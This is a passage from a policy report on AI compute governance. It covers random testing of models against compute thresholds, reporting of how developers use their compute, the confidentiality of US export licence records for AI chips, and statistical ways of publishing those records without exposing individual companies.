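Random testing is the only one of these proposals that would directly estimate how many dangerous models a threshold misses. Testers would choose models from a list, which could cover every general-purpose model released in the past year above some low level of compute, along with smaller models that many people download. Leaving out obscure models would save money, but the results would then apply only to the models on the list.

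Evaluators don't have to test every kind of model at the same rate. Suppose that, as in the invented country with 100 models, 20 are above the threshold and 8 of those are dangerous. Of the 80 below it, 20 are close to the threshold and 60 are much smaller. Evaluators choose 12 at random from each group and find three dangerous models among those close to the threshold and one among the smaller ones. The estimated number of dangerous models below the threshold is

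20 × (3 ÷ 12) + 60 × (1 ÷ 12) = 5 + 5 = 10

The threshold then covers 8 of 18 dangerous models, or 44%. Treating all 24 tests as one sample would overestimate the number of dangerous models below the threshold, at 13 instead of 10, and lower the share covered to 38%. This is because models close to the threshold make up half the sample but only a quarter of the models below it.

The estimate is still rough. Finding one dangerous model among the 12 smaller models tested is compatible, at the usual 5% level, with as many as 18 among all 60 smaller models. In that case, the threshold would cover only 26% of dangerous models. Testing more of the smaller models would narrow the range most.

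Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, so evaluators could start with these models without a new law. Testing closed models is harder because it requires the developer's cooperation or a legal power. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's answers are insufficient. A survey of randomly chosen models would probably need a clearer legal basis, because the sample would no longer be random if developers could refuse.

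Small developers may object to the cost, which the government could pay. Publishing the name of a dangerous open-weight model is a more serious problem, because it would advertise the model to people who want to misuse it, and nobody can recall the copies. Evaluators could instead publish only the rate and tell the developer privately. They might also have to warn defenders, such as the maintainers of software that the model can attack.

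### Reporting what developers use compute for

Chan and colleagues propose breaking down a company's compute use into pretraining, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of finished models, and serving customers. They think this is fairly feasible because companies probably already track compute closely to control costs. The main work is classifying each job, which software could help with. Companies organise their research differently, so their categories may not match.

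These reports could establish an upper bound on a model's training compute, though they would not show whether the model is dangerous. Suppose a developer runs 500,000 H100s for a year at 40% of their 16-bit speed, performing about 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total. If the developer reports that all forms of training took 1% of this, training any one model could not have used more than 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that year. Any model trained entirely within the year would be below California's threshold, unless it was built on an older model or the law also counted compute that the company had classed as something other than training.

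The reports would also show how much compute goes into running models. If a growing share went to internal use, that could mean AI systems are doing more of the company's research. A large amount of compute per task in the table would be a reason to repeat a test with more compute before calling a model safe.

Chan and colleagues rate this information as highly sensitive, because it reveals both a company's resources and how productively its researchers use them. They also warn that companies could understate how far they have automated their research for fear of government intervention. A cloud company's bills could confirm the total compute a developer used, but an auditor would need the developer's job logs to check how the developer divided it.

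### Why licence files are secret

The confidentiality clause of the Export Control Reform Act (U.S. Code, *Enforcement*) requires the government to withhold licence applications and decisions from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that releasing them is in the national interest. The clause also covers evidence from investigations and information that companies must report. The monthly reports under the November 2026 rule are therefore secret by default, and a chip register would probably be too if Congress created it under the same law.

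Researchers can't obtain these records through a freedom of information request, because the clause specifically exempts them. A research group called the Wisconsin Project tried in 1999, when an earlier export control law had lapsed. According to the D.C. Circuit's *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), the group requested all applications since 1995 to export dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to China and four other countries.

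In Congress, the chairman or senior minority member of a relevant committee can request any of the files. The committee may disclose confidential information from them only if the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of requests for 3.4 million chips. It cites the chairman's authority, doesn't mention a committee vote, and calls the release the most detailed public disclosure in the Act's history.

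U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires the Commerce Department to send two congressional committees an annual report listing each export license application, with its value and outcome, and the results of inspections. The first report was due in August 2026, but it is unclear whether the department sent it. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* notes that the committees could already request all of this information.

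The 2025 law is useful to the public because it does not exempt the report's overall statistics from disclosure. Those statistics cover only companies that are both in an arms-embargoed country, such as China, and on one of two BIS lists. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which includes Alibaba and Tencent, is not one of the two. The report also leaves out buyers in Malaysia. The statistics could therefore miss much of the trade that people argue about.

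The law on arms exports is more open about quantities. It also protects individual licence files, but eCFR's *Disclosure of information* shows that the government must disclose the countries and the types and quantities of arms unless the President determines that doing so would harm the national interest. A similar rule for AI chips would make totals public by default and keep customers' names secret.

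### Ways of sharing confidential records

Trade statistics offer a working model. Exporters file details of each shipment, and the Census Bureau publishes monthly totals by product and country. The individual filings are exempt from public disclosure unless the Commerce Secretary decides otherwise, according to regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile. The bureau also lets approved researchers study some confidential business records in secure facilities, where staff check their results before release. Four ways of sharing records on compute could follow this model:

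| Method | What outsiders get | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular totals | Chips requested, approved and delivered each quarter | Following the effect of a rule | A total from two or three companies can expose each one |
| Delayed release | Company figures after a year or more | Correcting old estimates | Too late for many decisions |
| Secure access | Results that staff have checked | Comparing individual contracts or shipments | Slow, and only a few researchers can take part |
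| Independent body | The answer to a set question | Rankings and tests of dangerous models | The public must trust the body |

Before publishing a total, statistical offices often check how closely one contributor could estimate another's figure. Suppose three developers used 600, 500 and 40 units of compute for reinforcement learning. The second developer can subtract its own 500 from the total of 1,140 and learn that the largest used at most 640, which is less than 7% above the true figure. If the office requires such estimates to be off by at least 10%, it should not publish that total. By contrast, DeepMind would learn little about OpenAI from a total for the five developers in Epoch AI's data. Using the median estimates, DeepMind could subtract its own compute from the total, but the resulting upper limit would be 161% above OpenAI's figure.

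The same check makes it hard to publish totals for chip licences. If Nvidia and AMD are the only sellers, either can subtract its own sales from a published total to find the other's. The government could publish a range, combine several quarters, or ask both companies for permission to publish the total. Nvidia already gives investors some figures for its sales to China, so it might agree.

Delayed release would be most useful for estimates that rest on assumptions about how companies behave. If Google disclosed in 2027 how it had divided its chips in 2025, Epoch AI could replace its guess for that year and make a better one for the next. The disclosure would not show who had more compute in 2027.

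Secure access to individual records suits questions that totals can't answer. Comparing Chinese companies that rent slightly more than 750 H100s with those that rent slightly less requires individual contracts, and matching serial numbers from diversion cases with those from machines in China requires records of individual machines. Either result could be published as a single number with a margin of error. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS share licensing information case by case with agencies that have no enforcement role, so a statistical agency could perhaps do some of this work without a new law. Giving outside researchers access would need a separate legal basis.

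An independent body could go further and publish only the answer to a question, such as whether OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind on a certain date, without giving either count. Readers would still need to know the definitions it used, since including Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models could change the answer. The body would also have to limit how many related questions it answered, or rivals could combine the answers to narrow down the counts.

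### The case against openness

Companies object that these records reveal their plans. A licence application can show which chips a customer wants and how many, months before it builds a data centre. Records shared with Congress could also leak. A lawyer told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that a company could sue after a leak, but its reputation would already have suffered. The committee said that the files in the November release included requests involving "possible chip-smuggling fronts". A company could lose business over such a suspicion even if it had done nothing wrong.

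This is a strong objection to publishing files with names, but a weak one to publishing totals that pass the statistical check. Secure access falls in between because it keeps names out of publications but adds some risk of a leak with each additional person given access to the files.

Publishing records can also help people evade the rules. If BIS published its inspections by country, smugglers could route chips through the countries with the fewest. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* gives a safer figure, 1,840 checks across 73 countries in a year. Smugglers can learn little from that total, but it is of little use for estimating smuggling without the number of AI servers checked and the number missing. BIS could publish those two figures for a whole region after the inspections ended, and withhold anything that might harm an open investigation,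 as the 2025 law already requires for reports to Congress.

BIS raised a different objection in 2021, after a senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee released data on licences to supply Huawei and SMIC. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* valued the licences at almost $103 billion over about six months. BIS replied that "an arbitrary snapshot in time risks politicizing the licensing process". It added that approved licences alone were not enough to judge its policy or learn much about actual exports.

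BIS had a point, and it applies to the 2026 release as well, since a reader could easily mistake approvals for deliveries.

But secrecy makes this problem worse, because the public sees only the isolated figures that politicians choose to release. Regularly published data would show requests, approvals, refusals and deliveries together, and a fixed publication date would stop either party from choosing when to release the figures. Totals can still mislead, because a fall in refusals could mean that BIS had become more lenient or that exporters had stopped making hopeless applications. BIS would therefore need to explain changes in how companies apply.

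### What governments and the public need

Officials who enforce a rule need to know which company or model it applies to. The public mostly needs enough information to judge whether the rule works:

| Question | What the government needs | What the public needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do thresholds catch dangerous models? | Each model's compute and test results | Compute ranges, and the share caught with its margin of error |
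| How many chips does China get legally? | Customers, orders and deliveries | Quarterly totals, including refusals and deliveries |
| How many chips go missing? | Serial numbers, buyers and sites | The share missing from a random sample |
| How much do Chinese companies rent? | Customers, their parents and contracts | Totals by region |

The division works less well when the question is whether the government itself acted properly. If BIS approved sales to companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military, totals from BIS would not show how carefully it had reviewed those sales, so someone outside the agency has to read the files. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, already can. It is not allowed to publish confidential information from the files, but it could report how many of the reviews had followed the rules.
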